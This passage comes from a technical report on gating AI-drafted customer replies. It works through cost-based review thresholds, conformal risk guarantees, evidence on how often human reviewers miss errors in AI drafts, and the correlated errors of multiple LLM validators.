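This rule assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. Lonkar also subtracts the reviewer's residual error, the chance that an output is still wrong after review. If that chance is 5%, the airline's threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.85. More replies are then released without review, because each review prevents fewer errors for the same $4. If reviewers instead stop only half of the defects they see, a review saves (1 − p) × 0.5 × $40, and the threshold falls to 0.80.

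The costs are hard to estimate. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) estimates them for content moderation, in which a model labels online content and people handle the cases it is unsure about. The paper calculates the cost of a review from the time it took and the reviewer's hourly pay, and estimates the cost of an error from the business lost when customers leave because of undetected errors. A review cost about 64% as much as an error, which gives a threshold of 0.36 under the simple rule. But when thresholds from 0.35 to 0.70 were tested on held-out data, the cheapest was consistently near 0.5. The paper's cost formula may explain part of the difference, because it counts errors double by adding a charge for each missed error and subtracting one for each caught error.

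An average cost can hide large differences between errors. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that a single threshold is not enough when a wrong "yes" and a wrong "no" have different costs. It is also not enough when the cost of an error depends on the topic. If a false refund promise costs the airline $800 and a wrong baggage allowance costs $30, the simple rule gives thresholds of 0.995 and 0.87.

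The rule also needs calibrated scores. *Act or Escalate?* proves that expected cost rises as a model's scores become more biased in either direction. The trained head in Alves and Vermeersch's study scored answers too low, so a threshold of 0.90 on its raw scores would have sent reviewers many answers that didn't need review.

### An example with 10,000 replies

Suppose 5% of 10,000 replies are defective. The automated check flags 80% of the defective replies and 10% of the sound ones. Reviewers read every flagged reply, stop half of the defective ones and release the rest.

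| | Defective | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All replies | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Not flagged, so released automatically | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |
| Flagged | 400 | 950 | 1,350 |
| – reviewers stop | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| – reviewers release | 200 | 950 | 1,150 |
| Released in total | 300 | 9,500 | 9,800 |

The escape rate is 300 out of 9,800, or about 3.1%, compared with 5% without a gate. The check catches 80% of the defects, but the gate as a whole stops only 40% of them.

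Here, a reply approved by a reviewer is much more likely to be defective than one released automatically. Of the 1,150 replies that reviewers released, 200 (17.4%) are defective, compared with 1.2% of the 8,650 released automatically. The reviewed replies have a higher defect rate because the reviewers received a far worse set and let half of the defects through.

Better reviewers would lower the escape rate more than a better check would. If the check flagged every defective reply, with the same number of false alarms, reviewers would stop 250 defective replies and the escape rate would be 2.6%. If the check stayed the same but reviewers stopped three-quarters of the flagged defects, the escape rate would be 2.1%. The catch rate of one half is an assumption, and real reviewers may catch more or fewer defects.

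At $4 each, the 1,350 reviews cost $5,400, or $27 for each defect stopped. Reviewing the other 8,650 replies would cost $34,600 and, at the same catch rate, stop another 50 defects at $692 each. An airline that loses $40 on each defect that gets through should therefore review only the flagged replies. Reviewing everything would be worthwhile if a typical missed defect cost $812.02, the amount Air Canada had to pay Jake Moffatt.

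### When there are too few reviewers

An airline with a fixed number of reviewers can't choose its threshold freely. If they can read 1,000 replies a day, the obvious policy is to give them the 1,000 with the lowest scores. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) points out that only the order of the scores matters then, so the scores don't have to be calibrated. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* proves that adding reviewers has diminishing returns, because the replies most worth reviewing are already being reviewed.

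Even a perfect review order can leave most errors unread. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) used 720 answers, 360 of them deliberately wrong, and allowed for 144 reviews, so at least 216 wrong answers (60%) had to go unread. A queue ordered by risk came very close to this minimum, as did one that also favoured errors that were serious and easy to fix. But the second queue included about 102 errors that a simple rule could correct, compared with 43 in the first, and left out every answer that distorted the scope of the evidence, because those are hard to repair. Park and colleagues give no credit for stopping an answer without correcting it, so their results matter less for a gate where reviewers can simply reject.

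Confident errors are a more serious problem, because reviewers who start with the least confident answers reach them last. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested this on financial questions, with reviewers reading 20% of the answers. Scores based on the model's output caught 7% to 25% of the confident errors, while random selection would have caught about 20%. Scores based on the model's internal state caught 26% to 40%, but an outside validator rarely has access to that state.

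### Guarantees on the error rate

Choosing a threshold by cost doesn't guarantee any particular error rate. Selective prediction methods aim for a target error rate by holding items with low scores. Alves and Vermeersch used the simplest version, which picks the lowest threshold that meets the target on answers already checked.

A single threshold chosen from few labelled examples is unreliable. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a judge passes the cases it is unsure about to GPT-6. A threshold chosen from 48 examples lost more than two percentage points of accuracy in 39.7% of trials. A rule that required a safety margin lost that much in only 5.2% of trials with 96 examples and 2.9% with 384. Increasing the number of examples from 96 to 384 also cut the typical share of cases sent to GPT-6 from 32% to 13%, because stronger evidence can justify a lower threshold.

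Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, compares several ways to calculate such a margin. In the simplest, a threshold qualifies only if

observed error rate + √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) ≤ target,

where n is the number of past items that score above the threshold and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. With δ at 10% and 1,000 such items, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. To guarantee an escape rate of 5%, the airline would need an observed rate of no more than 1.1%. With 10,000 items, the margin shrinks to 1.2 points.

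Other formulas can give smaller margins when errors are rare, but the margin is never zero. Lonkar stresses that a sample with no errors doesn't imply zero risk. To be 95% confident that its escape rate is below 1%, the airline would have to check 299 randomly chosen released replies and find no defects.

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) introduced a method that limits the expected loss on the next item. For a release gate, a loss is a defective item that the gate releases. The airline takes the lowest threshold at which

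(losses among n past items + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target.

The 1 added to the numerator counts the next item as a bad release. With 999 past replies and a target of 1%, the airline would choose the lowest threshold at which the gate would have released at most nine defective replies.

This limits bad releases as a share of all replies, which is different from the escape rate. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) defines the two separately. Suppose a strict gate releases only 500 of 10,000 replies, and 100 of those are defective. The gate meets a 1% limit on bad releases, but 20% of the replies customers receive are defective.

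The original method can't be used unchanged for the escape rate, because raising the threshold can increase that rate if it removes sound replies faster than defective ones, even though it never increases the number of bad releases. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) notes that the original guarantee can fail arbitrarily badly in such cases, and provides a version that covers the escape rate. The new guarantee is weaker if removing a single past item would shift the chosen threshold a lot. The airline can estimate this effect by resampling its data.

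Bai and Jin's method can limit either quantity and give more weight to worse defects. They tested it on AI-written chest X-ray reports, scoring each by the number of findings that were wrong or missing compared with an expert's report. They used 200 reports to train a predictor of risk and another 100 to set the limit. Over 100 random splits of the data, the average risk stayed at or below the target.

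Any guarantee forces the gate to hold some items. If a share μ of all items is defective and the target escape rate is α, Kotte shows that the gate has to hold at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of them, even with perfect scores. For a defect rate of 5% and a target of 1%, this is 4%, or 404 of 10,000 replies. Real scores also stop sound replies, so the true figure is higher. In Kotte's tests, the models made so many errors that the best formula could guarantee targets of up to 20% in only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target. But when it did give a guarantee, the guarantee almost always held on new data from the same source, with one failure in 409 cases.

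A guarantee also covers only what the labels measure. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a method that guarantees an LLM judge agrees with people at a chosen rate, with cheaper judges passing uncertain cases to stronger ones. On one set of chatbot comparisons where GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement with people, the method guaranteed more than 80% agreement while still judging almost 80% of the cases. Because the guarantee is for agreement with people, the judge will also share their mistakes.

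All these guarantees assume that future items resemble past ones. Formally, the old and new items must be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. A new refund policy or a new version of the generator breaks this assumption. A guarantee that holds across all replies may still fail on a single topic, as good calibration can.

Kotte tested what happens when the assumption fails by choosing thresholds on one dataset and using them on another. The gate missed its target in 14 of 16 trials. The test was severe because the target error rate was 10% and the models were wrong at least 40% of the time on the new data, so even a perfect gate would have had to hold at least a third of the items. A monitor that released items only when it had enough evidence met the target in all 16 trials, but it must receive the correct result for every item, including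 those it held. An airline usually lacks these results for released replies, because its staff read only the held ones unless the airline also samples those it released.

### How much a person still has to check

*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, July 2026) measured how much a confidence signal reduces reviewing. The study covered six document tasks from regulated finance, such as screening names against a list and reconciling account balances. Four models did each task in three set-ups, for a total of 72 configurations, each run three times. In the plain set-up, the model only did the task. In the second, it also had to cite a passage and state its confidence for each element of its output. The third added a step in which the model reread its output against the source and corrected it.

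Of the 72 configurations, 57 passed a demonstration, which required one fully correct run on one case. Only 32 met a production standard, which required 99% accuracy across all runs and identical output from identical input. It also required that at least 95% of the cited passages exist in the source and that the stated confidence separate right from wrong elements with a ROC-AUC of at least 0.70. Of the 25 configurations that passed only the demonstration, 22 were not accurate enough and 3 failed only because their output varied between runs.

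Ahuja then calculated how much of the output a person would have to check, starting with the elements with the lowest confidence scores, to leave no more than 1% of all elements wrong. Ahuja set the thresholds using half of the cases and tested them on the other half.

| Set-up | Share to review | Cases within the 1% tolerance | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
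| With citations and confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| With self-checking as well | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

Citations and stated confidence roughly halved the reviewing, but the error rate was too high in 3 of the 20 cases. With self-checking, it was too high in 4. According to the abstract, only self-checking fails to hold the tolerance, which doesn't match these counts. Self-checking nearly doubled the latency and didn't improve accuracy, which was 94.8% in both set-ups.

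Part of the saving from self-checking may not be real. Reviewers received 44% of that set-up's output, but with perfect hindsight they would have had to check 47% to stay within the tolerance. This suggests some of its thresholds were too lenient.

The 100% figure for the plain set-up also depends on the method, which lets reviewers skip an element only when a confidence score justifies it. Ahuja argues that this is realistic, because reviewers have no reason to check less than everything when a tool gives no confidence signal. But the plain set-up made no errors when extracting fields from fund documents, so a firm that knew this could reasonably check only a sample of that work.

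The confidence signals were weak, with average ROC-AUCs of 0.63 and 0.65, both below the study's production standard. A better signal might save reviewers more work. Ahuja also found that one answer in the answer key was wrong, so the scoring had penalised two models for correct answers. An airline that used wrongly labelled replies to set its threshold would not notice the errors unless it investigated results that seemed implausible.

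### Rules that require every check to pass

A gate with several checks needs a rule for combining them. If it averages their scores, a strong result on one check can make up for a failure on another. Lonkar argues against this for financial documents, where high overall accuracy can hide a lost minus sign that turns a payment into a receipt. Each critical kind of error should have its own limit, and good results on other checks should not make up for exceeding it.

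Kong and Cao (2026), in *From Subjective Judgments to Auditable Standards*, published a strict rule of this kind in August 2026. Their system, CORA, uses a model that can read images and text to score how much repetition a web page contains. CORA releases the model's scores only for kinds of repetition that it can test with specially altered pages, and only if the model passes all of these tests:

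- At least 95% of its outputs have the required format.
- Every correctly formatted output cites two to four pieces of evidence.
- It puts pages with low, medium and high repetition in the right order in every group of tests.
- At least 90% of its citations match what is on the page.
- It identifies the page's target correctly at least 90% of the time.
- At least 95% of repeated runs give identical output in the required format.
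- No single set of scores makes up 20% or more of its results.

If the model fails any test, CORA withholds its scores but keeps the raw output and a record of the failures.

Kong and Cao tested two small models, with 3 billion and 2.2 billion parameters, and CORA withheld the scores of both. The larger one got the order right in 10.2% of comparisons, and none of its citations met the standard. The smaller one never produced output in the required format. Both models gave identical output on every repeated run, so they would have passed a simple consistency test. In an earlier trial, the larger model copied the example scores from its instructions into all 77 of its outputs.

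Kong and Cao also tested the rule on 16 faulty sets of artificial outputs. A gate that checked only the format released 12 of them, one that also checked consistency released 10, and the full rule released none. But requiring every check to pass doesn't catch a fault that none of the checks covers. Kong and Cao later found that the rule checked whether citations were correct but not how many each output had. It released all eight sets in a new test in which some outputs had too few or too many citations. They then added a requirement that each output have two to four.

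CORA's rule determines whether a model and its instructions are good enough to use as a measuring instrument. It doesn't approve individual texts, although a release gate could apply the same logic to each reply. That would cause more false alarms. If seven independent checks each wrongly stopped 5% of sound replies, together they would stop about 30%.

### Approving a version of the system

The AGO gate, which Zeloni and colleagues described in October 2026, also applies to a whole system rather than a single text. It uses test cases, not live replies, to determine whether a new version of a system that answers questions from documents is fit for release.

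AGO first gives each test case a status. The operator sets each check to observe, review or block, and a failed "observe" check has no effect on the decision. Some faults, such as leaked personal data or a missing source, block the case whatever the setting. One blocked case blocks the whole version. If no case is blocked but at least one needs review or lacks evidence, a consultant must review the version. If AGO can't evaluate any of the cases, it marks the version as not evaluable.

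A statistical test then calculates the probability that the new version's pass rate is more than three percentage points below the old version's. In the stricter of two settings, AGO blocks the new version if this probability is at least 80% and sends it to review if the probability is between 40% and 80%.

Zeloni and colleagues simulated new versions that were five points worse than the old ones, using between 20 and 200 test cases. The stricter setting promoted 22.2% to 35.1% of these versions, depending on the number of test cases. A simple comparison of pass rates, with the same three-point allowance, promoted 29.3% to 41.8%. The improvement is modest, and AGO also blocked the new version or sent it to review in 23.8% to 48.6% of trials where it was exactly as good as the old one. The more lenient setting promoted 29.8% to 43.9% of the worse versions, so it sometimes did no better than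 the simple comparison.

AGO also requires a test of the LLM judge before its scores can affect a decision. For important decisions, the operator needs at least 100 cases labelled by people, including a good share of borderline ones. Zeloni and colleagues show why this test is needed. They tested two judges on the same 1,200 answers. GPT-4.1 nano returned perfectly formatted verdicts with plausible explanations, but its ROC-AUC for detecting unsupported answers was only 0.60. GPT-4o reached 0.78 overall, but its score ranged from 0.62 on legal contracts to 0.88 on another dataset. A judge that works well for one client may therefore be close to useless for another, so AGO repeats the test for each new field and whenever the judge model changes.

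## How well people catch errors in AI drafts they approve

The earlier example of 10,000 replies was based on the assumption that reviewers stop half of the defective drafts they read. In the experiment that most resembles a release gate, doctors stopped only about a third. Reviewers have done much better elsewhere, mainly when the errors were easy to see or the reviewer already knew what the text should say.

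### Why approving a draft differs from writing one

An employee of the airline who writes a reply about bereavement fares has to find out when customers must apply to finish the sentence. If the generator has already written "you can claim it up to 90 days after you travel", she will look up the rule only if something makes her doubt it.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system produces and to discount evidence against it. It can lead to what *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) calls errors of commission and omission. A reviewer makes an error of commission by approving the false 90-day promise, and an error of omission by not noticing that the draft leaves out the death certificate.

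Omissions are harder to spot because the reviewer has to notice what is missing instead of correcting what is there, as O’Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *For the record*, a review of research on AI-drafted clinical notes. Omissions accounted for most of the errors in the notes they reviewed. Litvak's test showed that AI reviewers have the same weakness.

Correcting a draft takes more work than approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort.

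Attention tends to fade when most drafts are sound, and up to a point this is reasonable. Lijo models a reviewer who searches a draft steadily and needs κ minutes on average to find a defect that is there. A defect costs R minutes to repair before release and c minutes to deal with afterwards. If a share q of drafts are defective, the reviewer minimises the total expected time by checking each draft for

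V = κ × ln(q / q†) minutes, where q† = κ / (c − R).

Checking isn't worth the time when the defect rate is below a threshold, q†. In Lijo's example, κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, so q† is about 0.85%. The reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each draft if 10% are defective, but only 50 seconds if 1% are. In both cases, 0.85% of all drafts go out with a defect, so the better generator saves review time without reducing the share of defective drafts that reach customers.

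In the same model, a reviewer who trusts the generator too much, believing that 1% of drafts are defective when 10% are, will spend 50 seconds on each and release a defect in about 8.5% of them. Lijo has not tested the model on people. Real reviewers don't work from a formula, but they do relax after a run of good drafts. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) quotes one regular AI user as saying, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

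### Doctors approving replies to patients

In April 2025, Biro and colleagues published an experiment in *npj Digital Medicine* on doctors who approve AI-drafted messages. Twenty primary care doctors in the Baltimore-Washington area each reviewed 18 drafted replies to patients in a simulation, and could edit a draft before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained serious errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

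- The name of a medicine was misspelt.
- Advice on COVID-19 vaccination was out of date.
- The reply did not recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- The reply treated a child's symptoms as a stomach virus when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* found that the average doctor missed about two-thirds of the four faulty drafts. Only one of the 20 doctors corrected all four. At least 13 doctors missed each error (Epocrates gives the range as 13 to 15), and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. The error in the child's case was among the most often missed, and only five doctors noticed it.

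Seven to nine doctors sent each faulty draft unedited, but 13 to 15 left its most important error in. Several doctors must therefore have edited each draft without catching that error.

In a survey afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

With 20 doctors and four errors, the study is too small to give a precise catch rate, and the doctors knew that no real patient would read their replies. On the other hand, 4 of the 18 drafts were faulty, probably more than a clinic would accept from a product it had bought. If reviewers check less as errors become rarer, doctors might catch an even smaller share of errors in practice.

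*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that doctors in live pilots used few of the AI drafts and edited nearly all the ones they used before sending them. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that clinicians edited most AI-assisted notes before signing. This suggests that doctors are less passive at work than in the simulation, but neither finding shows how many serious errors they removed.

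If the airline's reviewers caught a third of the 400 defective replies that reached them, instead of half, the gate's escape rate would rise from 3.1% to 3.7%. They might do better than the doctors, though, because they would know an automated check had already found something suspicious.

### Errors that come without a warning

Dissanayake and colleagues tested how much a warning matters in an October 2026 study of AI-written code. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed an automated check, and a comment explained the problem. In the last two, it passed the check but broke a less obvious requirement.

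Participants readily identified the faults that came with a warning, but they found and fixed only 28 of the 71 (39%) that came without one. The researchers had told them that the check covered only basic functions and that passing it did not guarantee correct code. Reviewers are in much the same position when they see that an automated validator has passed a draft.

Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks with an unresolved silent defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. They also spent longer when they caught the defect (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8), though they presumably spent some of that time repairing it.

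A visible failure seemed to keep people alert only briefly. When a silent defect came straight after one, participants caught it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they caught it in 1 of 11. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is very rough, but the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty.

Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, while beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference to how many defects people fixed.

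### Wrong suggestions in medical diagnosis

Research on automation bias predates language models. The best-known medical example is a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging findings. With each mammogram, they saw a suggested category they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

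| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment tested how people respond to a suggested category, not how well they check generated text. The AI was also imaginary, with an error rate far higher than that of systems in clinical use. Sánchez therefore treats the results as evidence that radiologists can be misled, not as an estimate of how often they are misled in routine screening.

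Sánchez also describes a small eye-tracking study that is more relevant to omissions. Ten breast-screening readers examined the same 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers the AI had failed to mark was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The readers apparently assumed that nothing was wrong where the AI had marked nothing.

Some apparent deference to AI may be ordinary human error, because people can reach the same wrong answer on their own. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, measured this in 260 simulated consultations by 13 family doctors. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see the suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't. The difference was not statistically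 significant.

The assistant also helped overall. Doctors had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the AI and 62.3% without it, though the research team included an employee of the company that makes it. The doctors in Biro and colleagues' study all worked from AI drafts, so their results can't be compared with unaided work. Some might have overlooked the child's ketoacidosis in a reply they wrote themselves.

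Training people to use AI may not be enough to protect them from its errors. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI received either ordinary suggestions from a language model or suggestions with planted errors. Those who received the errors reasoned less accurately. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether they would have done worse.

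### Where reviewers catch more

Human review removed most of the serious errors from notes doctors had dictated to speech-recognition software. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) compared three versions of 217 notes with their own careful transcriptions of the recordings. They counted an error as serious, or "clinically significant", if it could plausibly affect the patient's future care, including indirectly through billing or a lawsuit.

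| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Number of such errors |
|---|---|---|
| Software output | 63.6% | 468 |
| After a professional transcriptionist edited it | 14.7% | 41 |
| After the doctor signed it | 7.8% | 21 |

O'Kane and colleagues cite the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% as evidence that human review makes a meaningful difference. It does, but most of the improvement came from transcriptionists, whose job is to correct such text line by line. The doctor's review before signing is closer to an approval gate, and it reduced the number of significant errors by only about half, from 41 to 21, even though the doctors were checking their own words.

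The software's mistakes were also easier to notice than a language model's. It made about seven errors per 100 words, so transcriptionists had little chance to grow complacent. Many of the errors were nonsense, such as "neck veins are evaluated" in place of "follow up in 3 to 5 d". Subtler errors could get past both reviews. One doctor had prescribed oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours as needed. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back.

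In *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (2026), Christoph Trattner, a professor at the University of Bergen, describes how the Norwegian newspaper VG uses AI to suggest headlines, search terms and other details for roughly 200 new articles a day, but not to write the articles. A second model checks the suggestions. In October 2026, it rejected about one in six attempts across all the newsrooms that use the system. A journalist then checks the rest, and in some newsrooms an editor does too.

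At another Norwegian paper, Bergens Tidende, AI writes a short version of each finished story. Jan Stian Vold, the paper's development editor, estimates that the reporter needs between a few seconds and two minutes to check it, and an editor another minute or two. Writing the short version by hand takes three to five minutes. Vold thinks about one in ten of the AI versions needs a fix, usually because the grammar is clumsy or the summary misses the main point. A reporter who has just written the story can see at once that the summary misses its main point, which would be much harder for someone who didn't write it.

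These newsrooms show that a person can check every item at this volume, but they don't show how many errors the checks catch. Vold's figures are estimates. As far as Bergens Tidende knows, it has never published a critical mistake this way, but it would know only if someone had noticed one. Trattner discloses that two of the organisations in the article help fund his research centre.

The airline can adopt part of this arrangement by sending drafts about bereavement fares to the staff who maintain that policy. They would be more likely than a general reviewer to notice that the draft leaves out the death certificate.

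### Making reviewers commit to a judgement

A randomised experiment supports requiring written reasons. In *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), students wrote a short research proposal, and GPT-4.1 then suggested eight revisions, four of them deliberately flawed. One flawed suggestion, for example, relied on a made-up or misapplied theory and fictitious references. The main comparison covered 129 students, some of whom had to justify each decision to accept or reject a suggestion.

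Students who had to give reasons caught 59% of the flawed suggestions, while those who gave none caught 35% and accepted the rest. The students who gave reasons also accepted more of the sound suggestions (86%, compared with 81%), so they hadn't become more suspicious of everything.

The experiment was a single class exercise, and many of the reasons were superficial. A reviewer who has to justify 100 decisions a day might soon paste the same sentence each time. The airline could limit this by requiring reasons only for risky topics and asking for something specific, such as the policy line that supports the promise.

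A related remedy is to have reviewers record their own verdict before they see the validator's score. Tao and colleagues cite earlier research in which people used AI advice more critically if it arrived after a delay or only when they asked for it. This is the closest evidence for the remedy, but a validator's score may affect people differently than advice does.

Hiding the score is easy and probably sensible, but the draft can still influence the reviewer. To avoid that too, she would have to read the customer's question and the policy and decide on the answer before opening the draft. This would protect against both the false promise and the missing condition, but it would use up much of the time the draft was meant to save.

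### Planting known errors

An organisation can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by slipping drafts with known errors into the review queue and counting how many they stop. Ordinary approval records can't show this. *EduPanel* (2026) tested experts this way as they checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest, so an organisation that plants only large errors will overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch.

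It is less clear whether planted errors make reviewers more careful. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the second round. Every participant saw their results, so the improvement could have come from practice instead. The sharp drop after a single correct task suggests that an occasional planted error would not keep people alert for long. The organisation also needs a reliable way to stop planted errors that reviewers approve, or a customer could receive a false promise that was planted as a test.

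### Highlights and sources

Software can highlight doubtful passages, or facts in the source that a summary leaves out. In the clinician study in *CARE* (2026), reviewers of AI-written medical summaries covered 50.4% of the omissions without such help and 79.0% with it. But the second figure includes every omission the software flagged, even if the clinician did nothing about it. Only three clinicians took part, all of them co-authors, and nobody scored the summaries they produced.

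Highlighting could also make reviewers less careful with the rest of the text, as may have happened with the unmarked cancers in the eye-tracking study. A fair test would therefore count errors in both highlighted and unhighlighted passages.

Showing reviewers the source of each claim should help by making claims quicker to check. In Lijo's model, if source links cut the average search time from 5 minutes to 2.5, the share of drafts released with a defect would fall from 0.85% to about 0.42%. Poor access to sources can also cause false alarms. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), 124 crowd workers marked errors in summaries. Experts examined a sample of the marked passages and found no error in slightly over half. The workers had probably marked statements as wrong when they couldn't quickly find the supporting text in a long source.

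Results from actual reviewers are less encouraging. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested ways of presenting an AI agent's work to the people checking it. A new display showing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it didn't meaningfully change their accuracy.

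AI-written explanations are a weaker safeguard than sources. Sánchez warns that a persuasive explanation can increase trust without helping a clinician tell correct output from incorrect output. The reviewer can follow a link to the airline's policy page and read the rule herself, but an explanation from the generator is more text she has to check.

### Limiting the number of reviews

The evidence for limiting reviewers' workload is mostly indirect. Reviewers under time pressure are likely to check less, and the programmers who caught silent defects had spent longer on the task. A Swedish trial of breast screening, which Sánchez also reviews, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI support cut the reading workload by 44%, and 6.4 cancers were detected per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. The trial can't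 separate the effect of a lighter workload from the help the AI gave, but it is strong evidence that people can work well with AI on a narrow, well-tested task.

A score threshold alone does not reliably control the reviewers' workload. Yorke applied the same threshold of 0.99 to eight set-ups of GPT-4o that were about equally accurate, and the share of outputs flagged for review ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. For 10,000 replies, that range means 90 to 4,100 reviews, so a change to a prompt could overwhelm the airline's staff even if the threshold stayed the same. The airline would do better to set a daily limit for each reviewer and hold any replies above it until someone has time to read them.

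## Whether several validators are better than one

Programs and people both miss defects, so an organisation may want a second validator. The second validator's value depends on how many defects it catches that the first one missed.

### The arithmetic of a second validator

Suppose the airline uses two automated validators, each of which misses 20% of defective replies, and sends a reply to staff if either one flags it. If their misses are independent, both validators miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of defective replies. If they always miss the same replies, the pair still misses 20%.

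Most pairs fall somewhere between. If m is each validator's miss rate and r is the correlation between their misses (0 if unrelated, 1 if identical), then

share missed by both = m² + r × m(1 − m).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of LLM judges. At that correlation, the pair misses 10.3% of defects.

A second validator also adds false alarms. The table uses the earlier example of 10,000 replies, 500 of them defective, and assumes that each validator stops 10% of sound replies.

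| | Defective replies missed | Sound replies stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One validator | 100 | 950 |
| Two, unrelated errors | 20 | 1,805 |
| Two, correlation of 0.391 | 51 | 1,471 |
| Two, identical errors | 100 | 950 |

Overlap between validators shrinks the extra catches and the extra false alarms in the same proportion. If a review costs $4 and reviewers stop half of the defects they see, the second validator costs $93.50 in staff time per additional defect stopped, whether the correlation is 0 or 0.391. But the supplier charges the same fee even when overlap reduces the number of catches. On these terms, an airline that loses $812.02 on each escaped defect should buy a second validator, but not one that loses $40.

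Some of the overlap in validators' errors comes from shared sources. If every validator reads the same outdated policy page, they will all approve the claim that the bereavement fare covers international flights, however many there are. Giving validators different inputs can reduce the overlap even when they use the same model. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), three classifiers built on one model, each given different examples or context, sorted speakers at city council meetings. Individually they were right 84.7% to 86.7% of the time, and their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time.

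### An early case for panels

*Probabilistic Consensus through Ensemble Validation* (Naik, 2024) proposed releasing content only when several models agree on it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 78 multiple-choice questions with answers for India's civil service exam, and experts judged 57 of them sound. Claude, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 then answered each question separately.

| Rule for approval | Approved items that were sound | 95% confidence interval |
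|---|---|---|
| No panel | 73.1% | – |
| Two models agree | 93.9% | 83.5%–97.9% |
| Three models agree | 95.6% | 85.2%–98.8% |
| Two of three agree | 86.9% | 78.4%–92.3% |

The intervals for two and three models overlap almost completely. The percentages correspond to 46 sound items out of 49 approved by two models, and 43 out of 45 approved by three. The larger panel therefore released one fewer wrong item, but also three fewer sound ones.

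Naik's table of outcomes lists 19 sound items and 14 defective ones as blocked by the three-model panel. These two numbers appear to be swapped, because only switching them makes the totals match the 57 sound and 21 defective items that Naik started with. If so, the panel blocked 19 of 21 defective items (90%) and 14 of 57 sound ones (25%).

These are good results for a gate, but they don't show that a panel beats one good validator, because Naik compared the panels only with no validator. Claude was also on the panel that checked its own questions. And the method needs multiple-choice questions, since software can compare single-letter answers but not three models' differently worded opinions of a refund reply.

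### Nine judges, two votes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing randomly among the wrong answers would have produced a match a third of the time. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. The most accurate validators may therefore be the least likely to catch what the others miss.

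Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families on a task much like a groundedness check. For each of 1,000 items, the judges classified one statement as following from another, contradicting it or doing neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people on that item.

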